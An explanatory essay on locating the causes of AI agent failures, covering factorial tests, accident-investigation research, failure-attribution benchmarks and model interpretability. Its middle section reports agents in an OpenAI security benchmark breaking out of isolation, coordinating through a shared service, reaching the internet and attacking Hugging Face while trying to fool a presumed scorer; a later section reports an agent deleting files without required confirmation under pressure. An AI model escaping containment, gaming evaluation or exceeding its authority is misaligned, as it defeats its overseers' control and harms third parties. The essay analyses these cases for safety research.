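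Two causes are *redundant* when either alone is enough to produce the failure. Suppose instead that the narrow permission lets the agent delete single files and the broad one lets it delete whole folders. If the instruction is ambiguous, the agent deletes the current list by mistake even with the narrow permission. With the broad permission, it takes a shortcut and deletes the whole folder, including the current list, even when the instruction is clear. When both problems are present, neither is a but-for cause, because removing just one of them would not have saved the list.

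A failure can also come from an interaction between parts that each work as specified. The agent might move last year's lists to a temporary folder, as instructed, while a cleaning program empties that folder every night, as designed. Changing either program would save the lists, so these causes are jointly necessary too. But a tester who checks each program against its specification will find nothing wrong.

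The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed defining a cause as an *INUS condition*, which fits the jointly necessary case well. The ambiguous instruction is *insufficient* by itself, but it is a *necessary* part of a set of conditions that also includes the broad permission. That set is *unnecessary*, because a disk fault could also destroy the list, but it is *sufficient* once complete. The definition works less well for redundant causes, because Mackie also required that no other sufficient set be present on the occasion. When both problems are present, neither counts as the cause. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl avoid this result by letting the test change other conditions as well. Roughly, they would ask whether the instruction would have made a difference if the permission had been narrow. It would have, so it counts as a cause.

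In the pharmacy example, knowing that something is a cause isn't enough to know whether correcting it alone would prevent the failure. The ambiguous instruction is a cause in both versions, but correcting it alone saves the list in only one.

### Testing one change at a time

The table shows how often the agent would delete the current list in each version of the system, if it behaved the same way every time.

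| Version tested | Deletion needs both causes | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| Clear instruction only | 0% | 100% |
| Narrow permission only | 0% | 100% |
| Both changes | 0% | 0% |

If the deletion needs both causes, a developer who tests each change separately will find that each is fully effective. These effects cannot be added, because making both changes prevents no more deletions than making one. If either cause is enough on its own, the developer will conclude that neither change works and may discard both, although together they would have solved the problem.

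Starting from the repaired system and removing one change at a time gives the opposite results. When the deletion needs both causes, removing either change does no harm, so both look useless. If two teams then each remove a different change, the failure returns. When either cause is enough, removing either change brings back every deletion, so both look essential.

A *factorial test* avoids these mistakes by trying every combination. Let R₁ and R₂ be the reductions in failures from each change alone, and R₁₂ the reduction from both. The *interaction* is

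R₁₂ − R₁ − R₂

The interaction is −100 percentage points when the deletion needs both causes and +100 when either cause is enough. It is zero when the combined effect equals the sum of the two separate effects.

Even then, different combinations of causes can produce the same average. Suppose the pharmacy has collected 100 deletions, of which 50 needed both causes, while either cause alone was enough for the other 50. Either change alone repairs 50, and both together repair all 100, so the interaction is zero. The pharmacy would get the same totals if 50 deletions came only from ambiguous instructions and the other 50 only from broad permissions. To tell these situations apart, it has to check which deletions each change repaired, because each change repairs the same 50 in the first situation and a different 50 in the second.

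The search for failures can favour one kind of combination of causes. If testers collect deletions from a version that already has the narrow permission, they will find none that need both causes, because the permission prevents them. A clearer instruction will then repair every redundant case they collected, although it would have repaired none of those cases in the original system.

Real fixes also fail sometimes. Suppose a deletion needs both causes, and each change blocks one of them in 90 per cent of runs, independently of the other. One change alone then leaves 10 per cent of the deletions, and both together leave 1 per cent. The second change adds only 9 percentage points to the total reduction, but it removes 90 per cent of the deletions that remained after the first.

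Factorial tests soon require many runs. Two changes need four versions, five need 32 and ten need 1,024, and each version needs repeated runs if the agent's behaviour varies. Developers can test a selected subset if they are willing to assume that interactions among many changes are small. Jin and colleagues' trials, which tested the same written skill with different harnesses, show that even a few combinations can be informative.

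### How investigators choose causes

The pharmacy can rerun its agent in four versions, but investigators of a train crash have to reconstruct the causes from the remaining evidence, and they can always ask "why" once more. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, cite three reasons the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave for why investigators stop asking. They run out of information, reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or find something for which a cure is available.

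Cedergren and Petersen read all 35 railway accident reports that the national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009, apart from a few special types. They sorted the causes in each report into three levels. The reports gave most of their attention to equipment, physical processes and the actions of staff, and much less to company management, regulators and government. In interviews, six investigators from the three boards indicated that reports tend to reflect their authors' expertise. These findings don't prove the balance was wrong, because nobody has an independent list of the true causes.

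Their definition of a cause, a factor that is necessary but insufficient by itself, would also exclude redundant causes if applied strictly, since none of them is individually necessary. This probably had little effect on their results, because they counted any factor that a report described as contributing to the accident.

Manuals can steer investigations in a similar way. *Olycksutredning och sedan* (roughly, "Accident investigation, and then?"), by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012), builds on a 2009 study of eight investigation manuals. In that study, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen, the factors it covered and the steps it prescribed. All the manuals used *complex linear models*, in which several factors can combine but their effects run in one direction towards the accident. The manuals generally covered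 people, technology, organisation and information.

The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the accident model they start with, which Hollnagel calls "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Those causes then typically became specific problems to fix. An investigator who pictures an accident as a chain of events will tend to look for a link to break, and may never ask whether another chain would have led to the same accident. But the study compared manuals, so it cannot show how much two teams using different manuals would disagree about the same accident.

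Even an investigation that gives balanced attention to the causes can lead to remedies that address them unevenly. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) reports interviews with 22 Swedish investigators. Many of their investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which a practical remedy was already available. Lundberg and colleagues write that the choice of remedy depended only partly on which causes seemed most important. It also depended on how easy it was to find a concrete proposal and on resistance from the organisations that had to pay for it.

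Other Swedish studies suggest that investigators often start with a simple picture of what causes accidents. *Mental causal models of incidents communicated in licensee event reports* examined nuclear plant reports that involved human or organisational factors and found that most described a single cause. It also found that different models of causation were associated with different safety recommendations. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* surveyed 108 investigators and found that they disagreed about how far the "human factor" was the dominant cause of accidents.

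### System accidents and root causes

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies, serious accidents come from the design of the whole system. He classified systems by two properties. In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or easily observe. In a *tightly coupled* system, events follow one another quickly, with little time or slack to recover. When a system has both properties, several small failures can combine in an unexpected way and spread before anybody understands them. Perrow called this a *system accident* and considered such accidents "normal" for these systems, meaning that they will eventually happen, even if rarely.

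Perrow's system accidents usually involve some faulty parts, unlike the loss of the pharmacy's lists in the temporary folder. His theory also implies that a safety fix can make new accidents possible, because a new safety device adds parts and connections that can interact in new ways. In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) use his two properties to compare investigation methods, reasoning that a method suited to simple systems may fail on complex ones.

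Almost any accident can look like a system accident afterwards. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study safety management, observe that major accidents have proved safety models wrong, but people later explained those accidents as fitting an existing model. People can do the same with Perrow's theory unless somebody measures complexity and coupling before the accident.

*Root-cause analysis* is a more optimistic approach. Investigators trace a failure to an underlying cause, and the organisation removes it so that the failure doesn't recur. An article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) rejects the thinking behind many such methods, arguing that linear models are no longer adequate for modern process plants and that causal reasoning is not sufficient either.

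That goes too far for systems that developers can rerun. A factorial test is a form of causal reasoning, and it can detect interactions that a linear model would miss. Root-cause analysis also allows a failure to have several causes. If a deletion needs both an ambiguous instruction and a broad permission, removing either one prevents it, and investigators can reasonably choose the easier fix.

There is a stronger case for looking for an earlier cause when a failure has redundant causes, each sufficient to produce it. Suppose the pharmacy's managers had not been trained to use the agent, so they wrote vague instructions and gave it every permission it requested. Correcting either problem alone would not prevent the deletions, but training the managers could remove both. It would still be a mistake to call the lack of training *the* root cause without testing whether training prevents the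 deletions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wants this kind of analysis for AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address its causes. Those questions are worth asking even if the misbehaviour had several causes.

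### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Many found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. Together they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

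OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems, staff and training records, with outside security advisers | Six days on site, about 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and talks with nine researchers |
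| Main limits | It was investigating its own conduct | They could not query the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Causes named | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, habits reinforced in training and inadequate security controls | Impossible tasks, messages between agents, very large numbers of agents with long running times, and a mistaken assumption about scoring |
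| Purpose of the attack | Mainly to find solutions to the tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Remedies | Stronger isolation, more monitoring, changes to training and a better incident response | Outside the agreed scope |

Both reports name impossible tasks and communication between agents. This agreement is useful, but the reports are only partly independent because OpenAI supplied the data for both and drew on the outside investigation when it wrote its own.

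The agreed scope limited which causes the outside researchers could find. OpenAI asked them to consider whether the benchmark contributed, but the training of the models, the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's response were out of scope. OpenAI did discuss its own failings in its own report, which covers both weak controls and habits that training had reinforced. Still, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

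Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. The researchers say they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

The disagreement about purpose affects which fixes make sense. OpenAI describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks. But in their written reasoning, the agents assumed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. Telling the agents how scoring worked might have prevented the break-in, but they could then have submitted the illegitimate answers and received credit for skills they had not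 shown.

The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger than a reconstruction of one agent's reasoning. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, because agents worked longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that working longer also made them more likely to join the board. Separating the effect of running time from that of impossibility would require a test that varied them independently.

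The message board was also not enough to make every agent join the attack. During its most active period, over 90 per cent of the agents on the board took part, but at least one recognised the activity as malicious and declined.

### Remedies and what one incident can show

Events before the break-in show how a repair can fail when a problem has redundant causes. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had compromised the shared service, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased their messages, and blocked the weaknesses they had used. The first three recorded attempts to reach outside websites then failed. A test that only repeated the old attack would probably have shown that the repair had a large effect. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. The repair had removed particular routes, but agents still faced impossible tasks and still tended to look for unintended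 routes.

An earlier alert shows why adding one safeguard may also achieve little by itself. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Either a missing alert or a weak response was enough to let the activity continue, so better alerts alone would not have helped that day. OpenAI now calculates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have warned its security team more than a day before the break-in. Whether that warning would have prevented the break-in would have depended on how the team responded. OpenAI's plan sensibly covers the response too, by expecting staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

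Accounts of the same events can also differ in what they emphasise. OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the missed signals the main story. A reader of Axios might look first at incident response, while a reader of OpenAI's lessons on alignment might look first at training.

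OpenAI's remedies do not exactly match its list of causes. It switched off ExploitGym, but its longer-term plan lists no measure for finding and removing impossible tasks from other tests. The omission has a practical reason, since OpenAI explains that technical faults make it difficult, at the scale of its training, to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Making agents behave acceptably when they are stuck may be easier, but the system's safety then depends on the other fixes.

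OpenAI also built a new test of whether models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production software and system prompt reduced this behaviour by a factor of more than 100. The test changed the software and the prompt together, so it cannot show whether either alone would have been enough. It also used the kind of task that had led to the incident, so the reduction might be smaller on failures that OpenAI has not yet found.

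One incident cannot show how often such failures happen, how the fixes rank by the number of failures they would prevent, or whether every condition OpenAI names was necessary. OpenAI chose the transcripts for the outside investigation mainly by whether the agents had used the message board, so the transcripts provide little evidence about agents that simply gave up on impossible tasks.

OpenAI could answer some of these questions with a factorial replay in a sealed simulation. It could vary whether the tasks were possible, whether agents could communicate and whether they had the production system prompt, then compare the eight combinations. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since restricted, and the company told the outside investigators that even its own researchers could not query it. A replay with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran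 most of the other agents, would be easier to arrange, but any failures in it might have different causes.

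## Experiments in locating a failure

OpenAI could list several conditions behind the Hugging Face break-in without knowing which of them it needed to remove. Researchers have tried to be more exact about smaller failures. Some look for the step where an agent's run went wrong, and others for the place inside a model that produced a bad answer. Developers want to know the location because it suggests a repair. But testing the repair only on failures whose location they know can bias its measured effect.

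### Naming the agent and the step

Suppose the pharmacy splits its assistant into three agents. The first summarises the customer's question, the second looks up the medicine's label, and the third writes the answer. A customer asks about taking a cold remedy with a painkiller. At step 2 the first agent leaves the cold remedy out of its summary, at step 5 the second agent looks up only the painkiller, and at step 7 the third agent gives the customer a dose that is too high for the combination.

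*Failure attribution* is the task of reading such a record and naming the responsible agent and the decisive step, in this case the summarising agent and step 2. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When, with 184 labelled failures from 127 systems of several agents. They tried three ways of giving the work to a language model:

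- *All-at-once*: the model reads the whole record and then names an agent and a step.
- *Step-by-step*: the model reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the decisive error.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the record contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases. For the exact step, the best result was 14.2 per cent.

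Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because the scoring is looser. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a model can choose the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. There are also fewer agents than steps to choose from. In 121 of the Who&When records, nearly all the systems have two or three agents, and a random guess would name the right one about 36 per cent of the time. The logs from the hand-built systems average about 50 steps, so a random guess at the step would rarely be right.

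In the pharmacy example, if the developers knew only which agent failed, they would know only which set of instructions to look at. They would need to know which step went wrong to see that the summary had dropped a medicine.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows how an error spreads from one step to later ones. It reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods it compares, but all of those methods were still markedly worse at naming the step than at naming the agent. *DeFA* (2026) also gives credit for answers within one or three steps of the labelled one. This seems sensible, since a developer would read the neighbouring steps anyway.

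Locating a failure is difficult partly because the records are incomplete. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* notes that existing benchmarks record what each agent wrote but not the inputs and context it received. If the pharmacy had told its first agent to keep every summary under ten words, such a record would show the short summary but not the instruction that caused it. Giving the investigating models full records improved their accuracy by up to 76.5 per cent. Low scores on these benchmarks are therefore partly due to missing information that a developer with access to the system would have.

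Results are better for the coarser question of whether an agent failed through its own error or because the task was faulty. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that decides this, and tests it using three models with three levels of access, from reading the text to running code in a sealed copy of the environment. The best combination agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.833 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and produced plausible but unfounded defences of the agent. A developer who used one of them to filter a set of failures would throw away real ones, and could not then test whether a fix repairs them.

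### Benchmarks that assume one cause

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When a run contains several decisive errors, they label the earliest.

When a failure has jointly necessary causes, this definition selects only one of them. If either a full summary or a more careful lookup would have kept the pharmacy's customer safe, both errors are decisive, but only the summary is labelled. When the causes are redundant, there is no decisive error under this definition, because correcting either one alone would not prevent the failure. Yet every record in Who&When has a single labelled step. Either the collection contains no failures with redundant causes, or its labellers sometimes had to apply a looser standard.

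The much larger Who&When Pro does not rely on anyone's judgement of the cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses it to train and test an attribution method, the dataset's builders started with successful runs, inserted one controlled error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks, each with a known cause.

The labels are as reliable as such labels can be, because the same run succeeded without the error. But building the collection this way guarantees that every failure has one inserted cause. It leaves out errors that the agent noticed and corrected, and errors that would have done harm only in combination with a second error. A high score on Who&When Pro would show that a method can find a single cause, but not how often failures in real use have one. A method trained on these runs may also learn to predict a single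 cause.

### Repairing one step at a time

A more direct way to find a decisive step is to change it and see whether the outcome changes. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) did this with failed runs by single agents. For each step, a language model proposed three corrections that changed as little as possible. The researchers tried each correction in turn, keeping everything before the step and regenerating everything after it. If at least one correction led to success, they counted the step as causally responsible.

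| Benchmark | Failed runs | Runs repaired by changing a step | How the researchers judged the new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 (52%) | A model predicted it |
| MBPP (short programs) | 488 | 201 (41%) | They ran the program |
| SealQA Hard (difficult web searches) | 146 | 32 (22%) | A model predicted it |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web searches) | 335 | 149 (44%) | A model predicted it |

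In total, they repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7 per cent. They conclude that many agent failures are "localized rather than systemic", and write that only one to three steps were responsible in a large fraction of failed runs.

The result supports the weaker claim that changing one step was enough to fix a substantial minority of these failures, and that the changes that worked were usually small. For the other 57 per cent, the researchers found no single-step change that worked. Those runs may have had several causes, any one of which was enough to make them fail, or the agent may have lacked information that no rewording could supply, as Bonagiri and colleagues suggest for many of the web searches. The model may also simply have proposed poor corrections.

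They give no count for "one to three steps", and one of their side experiments is hard to reconcile with that figure. They took 100 failed mathematics runs and generated five corrections for each of 825 steps. At least two of the five corrections worked for 615 of those steps, or about six per run. If changing most steps can rescue a run, it is odd to say the failure was located at one of them. The description fits the programming tasks better, where 100 runs had 82 such steps in total.

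Several features of the experiment could also make failures look more local than they are. Regenerating the rest of the run gives the agent another chance to succeed by luck. The researchers defined the unaided agent's repair rate as zero, so they had no untreated control to measure how often a plain rerun from the same step would have succeeded.

The model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer but was told not to use it directly. Hiding the answer barely changed the share of corrections that worked in mathematics and slightly raised it in programming, but lowered it from 63 to 41 per cent on SealQA Hard. The model that predicted outcomes also made mistakes, and after checking 30 repairs from each web benchmark by hand, the researchers lowered their estimates to about 20 per cent for SealQA Hard and 38 per cent for MedBrowseComp.

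The way they recorded the runs seems to have created many of the mathematics failures. Their method needs an agent that writes out its work in typed, numbered steps. That agent failed 330 of the 1,319 problems, while an agent that answered in its own way failed 157. The repairs brought the first agent's accuracy back to 88.1 per cent, exactly where the second had been without any repair. If mistakes caused by an awkward format are easy to correct, the repair rate on this failure set will overstate how well the method would do on an ordinary agent's mistakes. (The programming counts need some caution as well, since the paper lists 523 successes and 488 failures among 947 problems.)

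A test that changes one step at a time can find steps that jointly caused a failure, but it cannot show that they acted jointly. It would show that both the bad summary and the careless lookup were causes. It would give the same result if the lookup had gone wrong only because of the summary and the agent could have repaired the damage at either step.

A run with redundant causes will usually be among the 57 per cent that nobody repaired. But the agent regenerates everything after the changed step, so correcting an early error sometimes removes a later one by chance. The failure is then attributed entirely to the early step.

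Changing steps in pairs would reveal redundancy but require many more reruns. A run with eight candidate steps needs 24 reruns if each step gets three replacements. Testing every pair would take 252, because there are 28 pairs and nine combinations of replacements for each. Testing pairs only in runs that no single change repaired would reduce the number of reruns.

### One label for each failure

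To decide which kind of fix to build, developers often sort failures by cause instead of by step. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) tested 12 language models as agents in simulated workplaces, where an attacker model pressured them for up to four turns. The study then examined 170 episodes that a judge model had marked unsafe. Four primary causes accounted for 143 of them: weak reasoning about authority (48 episodes), giving in to the attacker's pressure (40), misreading the context (29) and poor reasoning about consequences (26).

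In one episode, a user asked an agent for a list of old files that might be worth deleting. The attacker, posing as the user, then said time was short and told the agent to delete the largest batch without checking each file. The agent did so, claiming that the user had authorised it, although its rules required explicit confirmation for the exact files. The cause could have been pressure, a misunderstanding of who had authorised what, or a failure to consider that someone might still need the files. The deletion may have required all three, but anyone classifying it under a scheme with one primary cause has to pick one.

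That choice could mislead a developer about the value of a fix. Jia and colleagues also recorded which rule each agent broke, and in 79 episodes it was a limit on the agent's authority or a requirement to get confirmation. They labeled weak reasoning about authority as the primary cause of only 48 episodes, so they attributed at least 31 of the 79 to a different primary cause. Software that refused to run a dangerous tool without confirmation might have stopped many of those as well, but a developer who estimated its benefit from the cause labels would have missed them.

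The labels also don't show which failures depended on pressure, because the attacker applied pressure in every episode. Failures outside the 40 episodes labelled as giving in to pressure may have depended on it too. To find out, the researchers would have to rerun all 170 episodes with a polite user who had no deadline.

The same applies to timing. In 93 of the 170 episodes, the agent's earliest unsafe action came in its first two turns. This suggests that most failures begin early, though episodes could last only four turns, which gave late failures less opportunity to appear than a longer test would have. In a separate comparison of 180 scenarios, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent when runs could last ten turns, and for failures that build up over many steps it rose from 62.9 to 80.0 per cent.

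People may also disagree about the cause. Two people who read the same episode agreed 80 per cent of the time on whether it was unsafe. Choosing one main cause from several plausible ones seems harder than judging whether an episode was unsafe.

### Allowing for several causes

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents in a system investigate its failure together and lets each agent name one or more culprits. The agents review their own parts of the run, question one another and vote privately. The protocol then adds up the votes.

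One of their test systems simulates a rehabilitation clinic for children with cerebral palsy. It has seven possible sources of error, including a doctor, a physiotherapist, a walking robot and a parent. The researchers inserted faults into some of these, such as a false sensor reading or a parent who demands too many sessions. Five scenarios had one fault, nine had two and one had five. An answer counted as correct only if it named all the faulty sources and no others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the agents' votes and from a single model that read the whole record.

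| Model | Agents' votes, one fault | Agents' votes, several faults | Single reader, one fault | Single reader, several faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 68 | 29 | 32 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 56 | 16 | 58 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 12 | 30 | 4 |

Every model did much worse when there was more than one fault. Part of the drop is due to the scoring, because naming only one of two faulty components scores zero, the same as naming a working one. Partial credit would have shown how often the models found some of the causes.

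The comparison between methods favours the votes because the voting protocol uses the true number of faults, which a real investigator would not know in advance. It names that many components, choosing those with the highest scores, whereas the single reader had to decide how many to name. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues put the probability of a correct guess below 0.8 per cent, because seven components allow 128 combinations. But someone who knew the number of faults would guess a single faulty component correctly one time in seven and a pair one time in 21.

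The test also does not show whether the faults were joint or redundant causes. The correct answer is the list of components in which the researchers inserted an error, whether or not the final treatment plan depended on all of them, so one fault in a pair might have done no harm.

Discussion among the agents made the results worse. With DeepSeek, accuracy across all the clinic scenarios was 42 per cent for the full protocol and 63 per cent when each agent reviewed its own work and voted without hearing from the others. In a second system, which simulates a trading firm, the data feed reported financial results from the future, an odd but harmless flaw. Agents that voted independently mostly ignored it. After reading one another's reports, many added the analyst that used the feed to their votes, and accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two of the three models. They had begun to vote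 for what looked strange instead of what caused the failure. Human investigators could easily make the same mistake.

On Who&When, where each record has one agent at fault, the full protocol identified that agent in 50 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This is not clearly better than the 53.5 per cent from 2025, but the comparison is rough because the researchers used different models and only part of the benchmark.

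A live service also has failures that nobody can explain. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company's customer-service agent that learns from its own mistakes. Before any retraining, an outside model decides whether the agent, its written procedures, a tool, the judge or the infrastructure was at fault. Where possible, it replays the conversation and varies the agent's model, the procedures and the tools independently. If this does not isolate the cause, the failure keeps a "multi-cause" or "unknown" label.

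This is more honest than forcing a choice, and it helps in choosing the right repair. If a broken tool had returned the wrong order status, training the agent to distrust that tool would be the wrong one.

Retraining still needs a single location for the failure. The system cuts each conversation at the agent's first wrong decision and trains on a corrected version of that decision. If it cannot find a unique first wrong decision, it sets the case aside. If a tool went wrong first, the system sends the case to the people who maintain the tool, even when the agent later made its own mistake. Jiang and colleagues reason that the agent was by then working from false information. That is fair, but some of those later mistakes might have happened anyway, and the agent will not learn from them until they recur in a conversation where the tools work.

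### Locations inside a model

Replacing a step in a record does not show why the model wrote the bad step. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers called *activations*. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two similar prompts, one it handles well and one it handles badly. They copy the activations from one place in the good run into the same place in the bad run and check whether the answer improves. The pharmacy's developers could take a prompt that produces an overdose and a similar one that produces a safe answer, then try one layer after another.

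*Steering* changes activations without a second run. Researchers typically average the activations over examples of a wanted behaviour, subtract the average over examples of its opposite, and add the difference to the model's activations whenever it answers. Researchers use patching mainly to locate a failure, while developers could use steering in a finished product.

The best place for a repair may not be where patching has the largest effect. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a form of patching to find the layers where a model appeared to store a fact, then edited the weights in various layers to replace that fact with a new one. Where the fact appeared to be stored did not predict which layer was best to edit. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. For one of these, the patching results were related to success, but the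 choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

One explanation is that the two experiments measure different things. Patching shows where information passes through the model on its way to an answer. An edit has to override that information, which may be possible at an earlier or later point. In the same way, the pharmacy could prevent an overdose by correcting the summary or by blocking the final answer, whichever agent made the mistake. The study concerns facts in models that are now old, so it does not show that location is equally uninformative for unsafe behaviour in current models.

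Models also contain redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) in a language model and found that another layer partly made up for the loss. A researcher who switches off one part and sees little change may therefore wrongly conclude that the part had no role. For the same reason, a fix that disables the part responsible for a failure could work less well than expected.

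Even if one part of a network passes every test, other parts might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible explanation of a certain type. They found that several subnetworks could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one subnetwork could fit several accounts of what it was computing. They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the chosen one allows people to predict and control the network. This is reasonable for someone testing a fix if the test covers new failures, because two explanations that fit all the failures collected so far may lead to different repairs, and those repairs may not work equally well on the next failure.

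*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a more careful test of a location. The researchers chose one site in a model in advance, and changing the activations there rescued 13 of 27 failures. In 108 trials, matched random changes rescued none. Choosing the site in advance avoided the luck involved in testing many sites and picking the best, and the random changes show that disturbing the model was not enough by itself. If the 108 trials were independent, the true success rate of a random change was probably below 3 per cent.

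The researchers claim a local effect in only a subset of failures, and the results support that claim. The site did not rescue the other 14 failures, which may depend on another site, on several sites at once or on something less localized. With only 27 cases, the true share of failures that the site could rescue might be anywhere from about 30 to 66 per cent.

Steering is unreliable in a related way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that the same vector had very different effects on different prompts, even when the prompts resembled the examples used to build it. On some prompts it pushed the model in the wrong direction. Part of a vector's apparent success could come from irrelevant patterns in the examples, such as a preference for one of the answer options. Vectors often still worked with new instructions, but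 for several behaviours they failed after fairly ordinary changes in wording.

### Failures that nobody can locate

If the failures that investigators can locate are also easier to fix, a trial that includes only those failures will overstate how well a fix works. This is an inference for safety fixes, because none of these experiments tests it directly. The nearest evidence is about task failures. In Jin and colleagues' trial, better error reporting repaired failures about three times as often when the researchers could label them as when they could not.

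Bonagiri and colleagues count a step as responsible for a failure only if some correction of it worked, so in their experiment the link between locating a failure and fixing it holds by definition. If a later study tested the same kind of correction only on runs with a responsible step, all of those failures would already be known to respond to correction, and the success rate would be close to 100 per cent before allowing for chance. Across all the failed runs, the rate was 42.7 per cent.

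The food-delivery system's headline figure, for example, is subject to such a restriction. Its inspectors confirm a failure only if they can point to a unique turn where the conversation went wrong. Otherwise they record the case as inconclusive and do not count it as a failure. Over five rounds of retraining, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent, a reduction of 69 per cent.

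Jiang and colleagues say that this kind of rate is a conservative lower bound, because it leaves out failures that the inspectors could not confirm. Each rate is a lower bound, but the reduction between them could be overstated. Suppose another 3 per cent of conversations (an invented figure) fail without a single wrong decision, and retraining does nothing for them. The total would then fall from 9.42 to 4.97 per cent, a reduction of 47 per cent. Retraining could plausibly miss these failures because it uses only failures with a single wrong decision, the same kind that the inspectors count.

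Other measures of the same agent improved too. Its error rate in simulated conversations, where the test checks whether the right refund or cancellation took place, fell by about 16 per cent, from 7.0 to 5.9 per cent. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below that of the model the agent was replacing to 1.7 points above. The simulation and the inspection measure different mistakes, so we cannot use the gap between 16 and 69 per cent to work out how much the search for a unique turn exaggerated the improvement.

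The bias could also make some fixes look less effective than they are. On the programming tasks, Bonagiri and colleagues compared their one-step corrections with a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer. The rewriting repaired 80 per cent of its failures, against 41 per cent for the one-step corrections. Such a broad fix does not depend on locating the mistake, so a trial limited to clearly located failures might understate its effectiveness.
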